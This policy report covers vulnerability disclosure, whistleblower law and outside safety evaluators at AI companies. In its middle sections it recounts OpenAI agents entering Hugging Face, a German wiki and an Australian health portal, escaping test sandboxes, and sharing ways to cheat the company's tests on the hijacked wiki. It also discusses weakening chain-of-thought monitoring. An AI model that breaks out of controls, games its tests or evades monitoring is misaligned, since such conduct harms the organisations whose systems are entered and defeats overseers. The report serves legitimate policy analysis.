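Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tallied, he had checked 25, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low in severity. VulnCheck cites this against Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The comparison is not quite fair, because outside firms had reviewed the findings behind the 94.2%, while curl's reports came from a tool that leaves the checking to maintainers.

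### What the volume does to fixed deadlines

AI has given finders a reason to shorten their deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the 90-day limit was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Increasingly, if one model can find a flaw, so can another, whose user may be an attacker. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch gives users a false sense of safety.

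In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the insight and silence of people who report vulnerabilities are no longer worth much, since maintainers and attackers can run the same AI models themselves. When he led the security team for the Go programming language, he taught new members that they owed these people a prompt reply in exchange for both.

His argument is strongest for open-source software, which anyone can give to a model to read. It is weaker for the leaking service, because attackers can probe it from outside but cannot read the company's private code. Attackers have also shown little sign so far of using what Anthropic finds. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws with CVE identifiers, one of them a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. But attacks can go unnoticed, and the figure excludes flaws that are still secret.

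The same volume makes short deadlines harder to meet. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that assessing a report takes from hours to days, although the repair is usually quick. At one working day each, Anthropic's 45 reports would occupy one person for nine weeks, which fits within a 90-day limit but is about twice a 30-day one. Stenberg had already ended curl's bug bounty in February 2026, when worthless AI-written reports were overwhelming him. Later reports were much better, but he found that they took longer to check.

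Anthropic has tried to allow for this. It includes a suggested patch where it can, agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and will not apply the new limits to findings that no human has reviewed. But in November 2026 it acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Extensions may help tired volunteers, but if the finder grants them often, other software makers have less reason to hurry.

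Project Zero does the opposite. It once found a few flaws a year in products where it now finds several a week, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. It publishes on a fixed day whether or not the maker has finished a fix, which lets it automate the process. A company with paid security staff can plan for a fixed date. The maker of the leaking service should be able to meet a 30-day limit easily because it controls its own servers.

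A volunteer with dozens of reports waiting mostly needs help deciding which to deal with first. The U.S. government's Gold Eagle programme, a clearinghouse that uses AI to coordinate reports, might provide some. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations set priorities. Until such a programme works, finders can help these volunteers more by checking each report and supplying a tested patch than by setting an earlier disclosure deadline.

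## How whistleblowing and vulnerability disclosure differ

A researcher who reports a flaw to a software maker and an employee who reports a danger to a regulator both want the problem to reach someone who can deal with it, but the rules that apply to them have little in common. Most of the differences in the table arise because an outside researcher can examine a company's product, while an employee can also see how the company behaves.

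| | Vulnerability disclosure | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Usually an outsider with a customer's access | A current or former worker, often with access to internal systems and messages |
| Subject | A flaw in a product | A company's conduct, or a danger it has not dealt with |
| First recipient | The product's maker | A manager, an internal channel or a public authority |
| Deadline | Commonly 30 to 90 days, at the finder's choice | Usually none for removing the danger; EU law sets about three months for a response |
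| Publication | Expected, with credit to the finder | Not expected, and mostly unprotected in the United States |
| Risk to the reporter | A banned account, a lawsuit or prosecution | Loss of job, unvested shares and career; a lawsuit over confidential information |
| Shield | A company's safe harbour and prosecutors' policy | Statutes that the worker can enforce in court |
| Common failure | The maker ignores the report, or attackers use the flaw before users have a repair | The statute does not cover the report, or officials cannot act on it in time |

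### What happens if the company does nothing

Vulnerability disclosure relies on the maker being willing to repair its product, or becoming willing once customers know about the flaw, which is why the finder publishes if the maker delays. Whistleblower law provides for cases where a company knows about a danger and has decided not to fix it. If managers do nothing, the employee can go to a public authority, which may be able to demand documents, impose a fine or ask a court for an order.

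These remedies suit different kinds of evidence. Anyone with an account can usually check a published flaw by reproducing it, so nobody has to trust the finder. Outsiders cannot check an employee's claim that managers postponed a repair, because the proof is in the company's messages and logs. An official with a subpoena could read those messages, but the public would have only the employee's word against the company's. This difference in evidence is also a good reason for whistleblower laws to protect employees whose reasonable beliefs turn out to be wrong. A finder can repeat a test until the result is clear, but an employee may have seen only part of an exchange between managers.

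Reporting the exposed weights is a matter of whistleblowing rather than vulnerability disclosure, even though the fault is technical and someone could correct it in an afternoon. The engineer cannot give the company 90 days and then publish, because publication would breach the confidentiality agreement and show thieves where to look. The managers already know about the fault, and an authority needs to hear that they chose to leave it until after the launch.

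If the company running the leaking service ignored the researcher for months while assuring customers that their conversations were private, the researcher would have evidence of misconduct as well as a flaw. Anyone may complain to a regulator about that misconduct, but whistleblower law would not protect the researcher, and a ban from the service would not count as retaliation.

The threat of publication puts little pressure on a company whose customers do not care about the flaw, and publishing is dangerous when no fix exists. An authority can investigate a whistleblower's report in private, but it needs staff who understand it, the legal power to act, and enough time.

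### Four cases near the line

Suppose an employee of the company, rather than an outside researcher, notices that the service shows users each other's conversations, reports it, and gets no reply. California requires businesses to take reasonable care of personal information, so the employee can probably report a suspected violation of the law to the Attorney General and be protected from retaliation. The employee would have a harder time qualifying for protection if the flaw were a prompt that made the model give dangerous answers, because such a flaw may not break any law unless the company had promised to prevent it.

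An outsider with either flaw could ask CERT/CC to step in. An employee who did so would be giving confidential information to a university centre, which may not count as a government agency under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The employee may understand the flaw better than any outsider but have fewer safe ways to make it public. A company could easily correct this by promising that any staff-reported flaw in a released product will go to an outside coordinator if it remains unrepaired after 90 days.

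A contractor who tests unreleased models under a secrecy agreement is in a worse position than an employee or an outside researcher. The contractor has much of an employee's access but lacks an employee's protection in California and an outsider's freedom to publish. If the contractor finds that a model can help make a weapon and tells an official, federal trade-secret immunity may prevent a trade-secret lawsuit, but the developer could still end the contract. If the contractor works for a testing firm, that firm also has a commercial reason to keep the developer happy. Until California protects contractors, as New York does, testers should ask for a clause that lets them report dangers to public authorities and forbids the developer from ending the contract for doing so.

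If a model can break into hospital computers, its developer may have nothing to patch. A repair deadline then makes no sense, though a deadline based on how long hospitals need to prepare might. An outside researcher who discovered this ability in a released model would do best to tell the developer and the government, then publish that the ability exists without describing the method.

Whether an employee has wrongdoing to report depends on how the company responds. If the company restricts the model and warns the hospitals, there is none. If it releases the model in breach of its published safety framework, any employee can report a breach of SB 53. The case is harder when the framework allows the release but the employee still thinks it is reckless. California law then protects only covered employees, and only if the danger counts as a catastrophic risk. S. 1792 sets a more useful test,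 which is whether the company has dealt with the danger appropriately.

The last case is an employee who reports a flaw through the company's own bug bounty, perhaps under a pseudonym after a manager has ignored it. Companies usually exclude their staff from these schemes, since an engineer could otherwise profit from colleagues' mistakes, so submitting the report may itself break a rule. The report may also not qualify as a protected disclosure, because it may not reach anyone with the authority that section 1102.5 requires. The company's security staff may have that authority, but an outside firm that sorts bounty reports probably does not.

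A pseudonym would also make it harder to prove later that managers knew who sent the report. A bounty report doesn't trigger the updates and reports to directors that SB 53 requires for its anonymous channel. The bounty may still be the fastest way to get the flaw fixed, but an employee who uses it should also report the flaw to a supervisor in a dated message, or through the anonymous channel if it is open to them. Either report should say which law or published promise the company appears to be breaking.

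### When OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or programming environment. Three of these incidents are documented well enough to compare what OpenAI knew with what it told others.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Australian Medicare portal |
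|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July, for about two and a half days | Spring, for about two months | 19 June |
| Knowledge inside OpenAI | Related warning signs from late May; the attack itself only after Hugging Face had contained it | By June, according to outside researchers | On record by 12 August |
| Notice to the victim | Hugging Face found the attack itself and learned of OpenAI's role in the week of 21 July | No notice is publicly known | 10 September |
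| Notice to the public | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 4 September, by outside researchers and Reuters | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's duty or route | No duty under SB 53, on the usual reading | Possible duty to the EU's AI Office, which received a report | Email to an inbox for security tips |

One of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure how well they hack. No outside researcher could have tested the unreleased model beforehand and reported a flaw in it. But employees did see warning signs. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission a month before the company's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).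 On-call staff examined the June alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI acknowledged in August that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Sources told iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The company said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that it learned of OpenAI's part only the following week.

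OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack to California. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident count only if someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophic risk comes about. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit the deception. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is open to dispute, because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have to show both deception and the increase in catastrophic risk.

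KQED contrasts this gap with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose what happened. A hacked company can therefore have a clearer duty to disclose a break-in than the company whose agents carried it out. Legislators presumably assumed that intruders would be criminals, who would ignore a duty to report themselves.

The German wiki incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant site as a message board to exchange ways of cheating on the company's tests, came to light differently. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the open web. Reuters made the incident public the day the research appeared, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

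Outsiders could find the edits, but they needed insiders to learn what the company had known. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this leaves open whether other people had. The company has not said when it learned of the wiki. It called the episode an example of misalignment, meaning that the AI had not followed human intentions, and said it was similar to others it had disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

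That was a reasonable description of American law, but the law did not require the company to stay silent. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Nolan says the deadline is 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. If OpenAI knew in June and the incident was legally serious, the report was due by mid-July. The incident may not have met the act's definition, which concerns harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, because few people were using the site.

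In the Medicare case, OpenAI used the methods of vulnerability disclosure to report an intrusion by its own agent. The agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September they wrote to the agency's address for public tips about a "security vulnerability". They offered evidence and a briefing, and said they had found no sign that the model had reached patients' records.

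Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on the correspondence, which Australia's parliament later received. The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. A researcher who has noticed a weakness but not exploited it can reasonably use such an inbox, but a company whose agent has already taken data should contact the people who respond to breaches and say in the first line that a breach has happened.

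The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. Five days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologised for the access and for the company's response. Albanese said the company had been constructive since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

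### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page instead of SB 53. They are the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisance, which is interference with the rights of a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be weak, ignored or missed signs that agents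 had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that it misled customers and the public by assuring them that it strictly controlled such tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The claim about misleading assurances looks more straightforward, because a court can compare OpenAI's published statements with its logs. The nuisance claim is less tested. California's courts have applied the idea to lead paint in old houses, but that paint stayed where people lived, whereas OpenAI can answer that each of its incidents was brief and is over. Bonta would presumably reply that the testing continues. These are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but printed no response in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

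Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI might have legitimate reasons for withholding some information, such as protecting victims' security or its own. But if the allegation is right, even an authority with legal powers had trouble learning what the company's staff already knew.

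The suit could make it safer for employees to report similar conduct. Before November, an employee who thought careless testing was unlawful would have had little to cite as reasonable cause for that belief. Now that employee can point out that the state's chief law officer agrees. Dismissal of the suit would weaken the argument but would not necessarily make an earlier belief unreasonable.

Four advocacy groups have brought a separate case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks court orders against all five and relies heavily on press reports and the companies' own public warnings about AI.

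### What a protected report could have changed

An employee who saw the warning signs in late May had roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The best chance of preventing it was to report the problem inside the company, where someone could have stopped the evaluation or repaired the test environment the same day. The employee might have used SB 53's anonymous channel to get a warning past the staff who let the evaluation continue, but because directors receive updates quarterly, the warning could lawfully have reached them after the attack.

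A report to the Attorney General would probably not have led to legal action in time to prevent the attack. Even after the attack was public, his office took about three months from opening an investigation to filing suit. An urgent call from a state official might still have made OpenAI's executives look at the tests again.

The employee's protection would have been uncertain, depending mainly on whether the weak test environment appeared to break a promise in OpenAI's published framework or contradict what the company had told customers.

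Employees may also have stopped seeing such events as worth reporting. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes a staff member who told *Time* that the attack felt like a big warning from outside but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. Legal protection does little to encourage people to report a danger they have come to regard as routine. Blumenthal also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, which would help show whether staff had not reported them or directors had not acted.

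A protected report could have done more to end the silence afterwards. If employees knew about the wiki in June, one of them could have told the Attorney General then, and his staff would have begun their August investigation knowing that Hugging Face was not the only case. The employees who spoke to Reuters reached the public, but at much greater legal risk. Telling the members of Congress who asked about other incidents would have been safer only if a court read California's statutes broadly.

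In the Australian case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. Nobody at the company is known to have recognised the breach during the first 54 days. Better monitoring could have shortened that period, but whistleblower protection could not. An employee who learned of the breach on 12 August and reported it could have shortened the delay by at most the remaining 29 days. Writing directly to Services Australia would have been risky, because California's law does not clearly protect reports to foreign governments. A report to the FBI would have been safer if the employee reasonably believed that the intrusion broke American law, and the FBI could have warned Australia. But hacking offences generally require intent, and OpenAI had not told its agent to break in.

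An employee could now help most by talking to Bonta's investigators. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows that someone broke the law. Investigators who know only that OpenAI lost control more than 80 times have to ask about everything. An employee could tell them which incidents affected outsiders, who decided not to notify the victims, and where the company keeps the records.

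California could also legally require developers to tell an organisation within 72 hours if their agents had entered its systems without permission. The rule could be modelled on Europe's deadline for reporting leaks of personal data. OpenAI would then have had to write to Services Australia by 15 August. From the next day, any employee who knew that it had not done so could have reported a breach of law, and would not have needed to be a covered employee or to predict a catastrophe.

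## Sharing information with outside safety evaluators

Some of the most detailed public information about the Hugging Face attack came from organisations that OpenAI had invited to examine its internal records. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had six days to do this, and METR released a report in late August 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the report revealed more about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though its authors called their investigation "brief". Nolan notes that OpenAI drew criticism at the time for giving METR so little time and access.

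An outside evaluator is an organisation that a developer lets test its models or examine its practices under agreed terms. Evaluation is a third way for information about a danger to get out of an AI company, alongside whistleblowing and vulnerability disclosure, but it depends far more on the company's permission. A whistleblower can go to an authority and a researcher can test a public product without permission. An evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show and usually gives the developer a chance to redact the results.

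### Why evaluators need employees

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testing the finished model reveals little about, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

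To examine a company's procedures, an evaluator needs internal records and employees to explain them. Those employees have to say which of the many logs matter and what the company has left out of them. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's technical point of contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

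Two events in September are relevant to the dispute. On 1 September, The Information reported on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns that the technique made the model harder to monitor. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company.

On 8 October the three researchers published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They gave their side of the story in the letter and in posts on X.

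| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this verbally and gave no details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
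| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Besides his contacts concerning METR, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve readable chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading this reasoning, and some new designs could make it harder to read or remove it. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it.

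Korbak and colleagues also denied giving The Information its story and said it had undermined their efforts to limit such designs. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board that someone had shared, but OpenAI had never raised it with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

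OpenAI replied on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and told staff that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

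### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI has not publicly said what information was shared, who received it, or which policies the researchers broke. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan. The public evidence is consistent with one of the researchers giving away the design of an unreleased system without permission, for which most companies would have dismissed them. It is also consistent with Korbak merely telling METR how to read a log, which would make the dismissal look much worse.

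The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the investigation was the first of its kind and the company was working out its rules as it went. A general rule against sharing confidential information can be clear and still leave an employee unsure what an invited investigator may see. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute without revealing secrets by publishing the rules it says the researchers broke and the dates they took effect.

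Wang's account should be the easiest to check. Email logs would show how many of the executive's messages she opened, and the IT department should have a record of her request. A single accidental click, reported within minutes, does not fit OpenAI's claim of repeated violations. OpenAI may know of something she has not mentioned, or its one-sentence description of three different cases may not fit hers.

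METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

### Whether the law protects such contact

Most California employees work at will, so the law would probably help the three researchers only if OpenAI had punished them for a protected disclosure. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote soon after the news broke that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. But he pointed out that California protects reports to the government and within the company, not reports to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as concluding that sharing information with outside safety organisations is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of". Bullock added that such sharing probably shouldn't be protected, though this did not make the dismissals right.

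Bullock's reading of the law appears correct. METR is not a government agency, and its staff have no authority over OpenAI's employees, so it is not among the recipients listed in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code or in SB 53. Even proof of a crime would not change that, and the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators. An employee who briefs an evaluator therefore relies entirely on the employer's permission and may have trouble proving later what the employer permitted.

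There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure to an outside safety evaluator. Anyone can found an organisation and say it works on AI safety. No whistleblower statute requires a private group to store secrets securely, and the group cannot order a company to fix anything. Protecting disclosures to all such groups would be almost the same as protecting disclosure to the public.

The researchers' argument is mainly about permission. OpenAI had given Korbak the task of talking to METR, so he does not claim a right to defy the company by doing so. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if OpenAI can now dismiss people for conduct it considered normal last month, everyone there has to guess what is allowed. They have an interest in saying so, but they are probably right about the effect on their former colleagues. An employee may lose their job for telling an evaluator too much, but nobody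 is likely to notice if they say too little. A sensible employee will therefore say less when the rules are unclear, and the evaluator will not know what is missing.

Different facts could still support a claim. If one of the three had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework, that report would qualify under section 1102.5, and OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss them for it, even if they had also spoken to METR. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. The dismissals also came within days of the California Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI, and an employer may not punish staff because it believes they might talk to the state. But none of the three has publicly described a report of lawbreaking or contact with the Attorney General's office, and none is known to have sued.

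Before the researchers had spoken, Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals outrageous, wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", and said he would send the company a demand for transparency. In an earlier letter to Altman about the Hugging Face attack, released by Casar's office, he and others called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. Koch's opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

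It is doubtful that the researchers were "whistleblowers," even by their own accounts. Korbak says he was doing his job, and Balesni says he was doing his job with senior people's knowledge. Neither says he went to outsiders to report wrongdoing at OpenAI. Casar's demand for an explanation is still reasonable, because a company that can dismiss the people who brief its evaluators has considerable influence over what the evaluators find.

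### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with evaluators

In September 2026, before the dismissals, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR check its safety practices and assess its models. Altman's promise followed on 12 September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as "embedded assessors".

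| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
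| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of such terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee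 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee.

The rule about internal models seriously restricts whom evaluators can warn. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face attack, and an evaluator who found a similar danger under these terms could warn the board committee but not the public. Transluce mentions no right to tell a government body, though federal trade-secret immunity would still cover an evaluator who reported suspected lawbreaking to an official in confidence.

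*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which cover what employees say. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

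Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the records and publish what it found. If the records were missing, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. Asking would protect the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but it would also reveal that someone had talked, and OpenAI might easily guess who.

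Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

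The programme is much less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but is glad that OpenAI ran it voluntarily. His view seems the fairest, because several weeks or months inside the company, with raw reasoning and training records, is a large improvement on the six days that METR and Redwood had. On 4 December, however, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. The limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models could act against users.

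Anthropic's dealings with METR show both the value of such access and its limits. Using internal data, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been up to October 2025. It also said that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's ability to contradict Anthropic publicly shows that it has some independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

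Embedded assessors would help with some dangers more than others. An assessor reviewing the company's evaluations might notice the skipped test without being told by an employee. The engineer with the exposed weights would gain little, because none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check who can copy the weights. An assessor who heard about the contractors' accounts would have to raise them with the company that had postponed the repair.

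### Possible repairs

Written rules are the easiest fix, and OpenAI has said it agrees with the recommendation to produce them. The rules should list what staff may show an evaluator without asking, such as test results and monitoring records, and what they may never show, such as the weights. For everything in between, the rules should name someone who will answer in writing within a day. A first mistake made in good faith should lead to a correction rather than dismissal. Under such rules, Korbak would have had either written permission or a written refusal that he had ignored, and the public dispute would have been much shorter.

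The company would still write these rules and could change them. Apollo's list of approved employees is already a clear rule, and it lets the company see when an unapproved employee approaches the evaluators. An employee who thinks managers are hiding something from the evaluators needs a reporting route that managers do not control.

A legislature could protect employees who share information with certain outside safety evaluators. It could start with the state-recognised verifiers that California's SB 813 provides for, rather than include every group that studies AI safety. The protection could cover an employee who gives such an organisation information relevant to an assessment it is carrying out, provided that the organisation meets security standards and reports serious dangers to the Attorney General. This would answer the main objections to protecting disclosures to private recipients,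 and would let employees speak to someone with the expertise to understand them.

An evaluator that depends on the developer for access might still hesitate to pass a warning on, so evaluators need protection themselves. A METR employee has some protection against retaliation by METR, but if METR told the Attorney General about a danger at OpenAI, OpenAI could decline to work with METR again. The promises to evaluators in Europe's code of practice do not clearly prevent that. The usual remedies would not help much either. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI, so it would have no lost pay to recover. If it lost access, a court would have to order OpenAI to restore it.

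A law that forced companies to keep evaluators they no longer trusted might discourage them from inviting any. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting only the agreed term of an assessment, so that a company could decline to renew it but could not end it early because the evaluator had reported to officials. They could also require large developers to have outside assessments, which would make it harder for a developer to refuse all evaluators in order to avoid a troublesome one.

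Altman promised employee-like access in a post on X. OpenAI could strengthen that promise now by writing specific terms of access into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. Any employee who saw the company withhold what it had promised could then report a breach of law.

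## Why whistleblower protection is counted as part of secure AI development

An outside assessor can miss a security weakness if nobody inside the company points it out. Official texts in Europe and the United States now treat protecting insiders who could do so as part of developing AI safely. They give different reasons, and there is little evidence for some of them.

### Where the idea appears

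The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the fullest connection between whistleblower protection and secure AI development. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

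Companies that sign the chapter promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives seven examples of what that involves, and four of them concern employees who speak up:

- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know how to do so;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports;
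- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
- the company does not retaliate "in any form" against someone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Under the code, retaliation includes dismissal, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace. The surveys are a good idea because staff may not know about or trust even an excellent policy. But these measures are only examples, and the code gives employees no right to sue a company that falls short of them.

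The same chapter says companies should guard unreleased model weights by keeping a register of every device that stores them, setting alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and checking at least every six months who has access. A proper check would have found the contractors' accounts in the case of the exposed weights. The chapter also calls for bug bounties and a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems. It therefore covers both vulnerability disclosure and whistleblowing, but it lists disclosure under security and whistleblowing under risk management.

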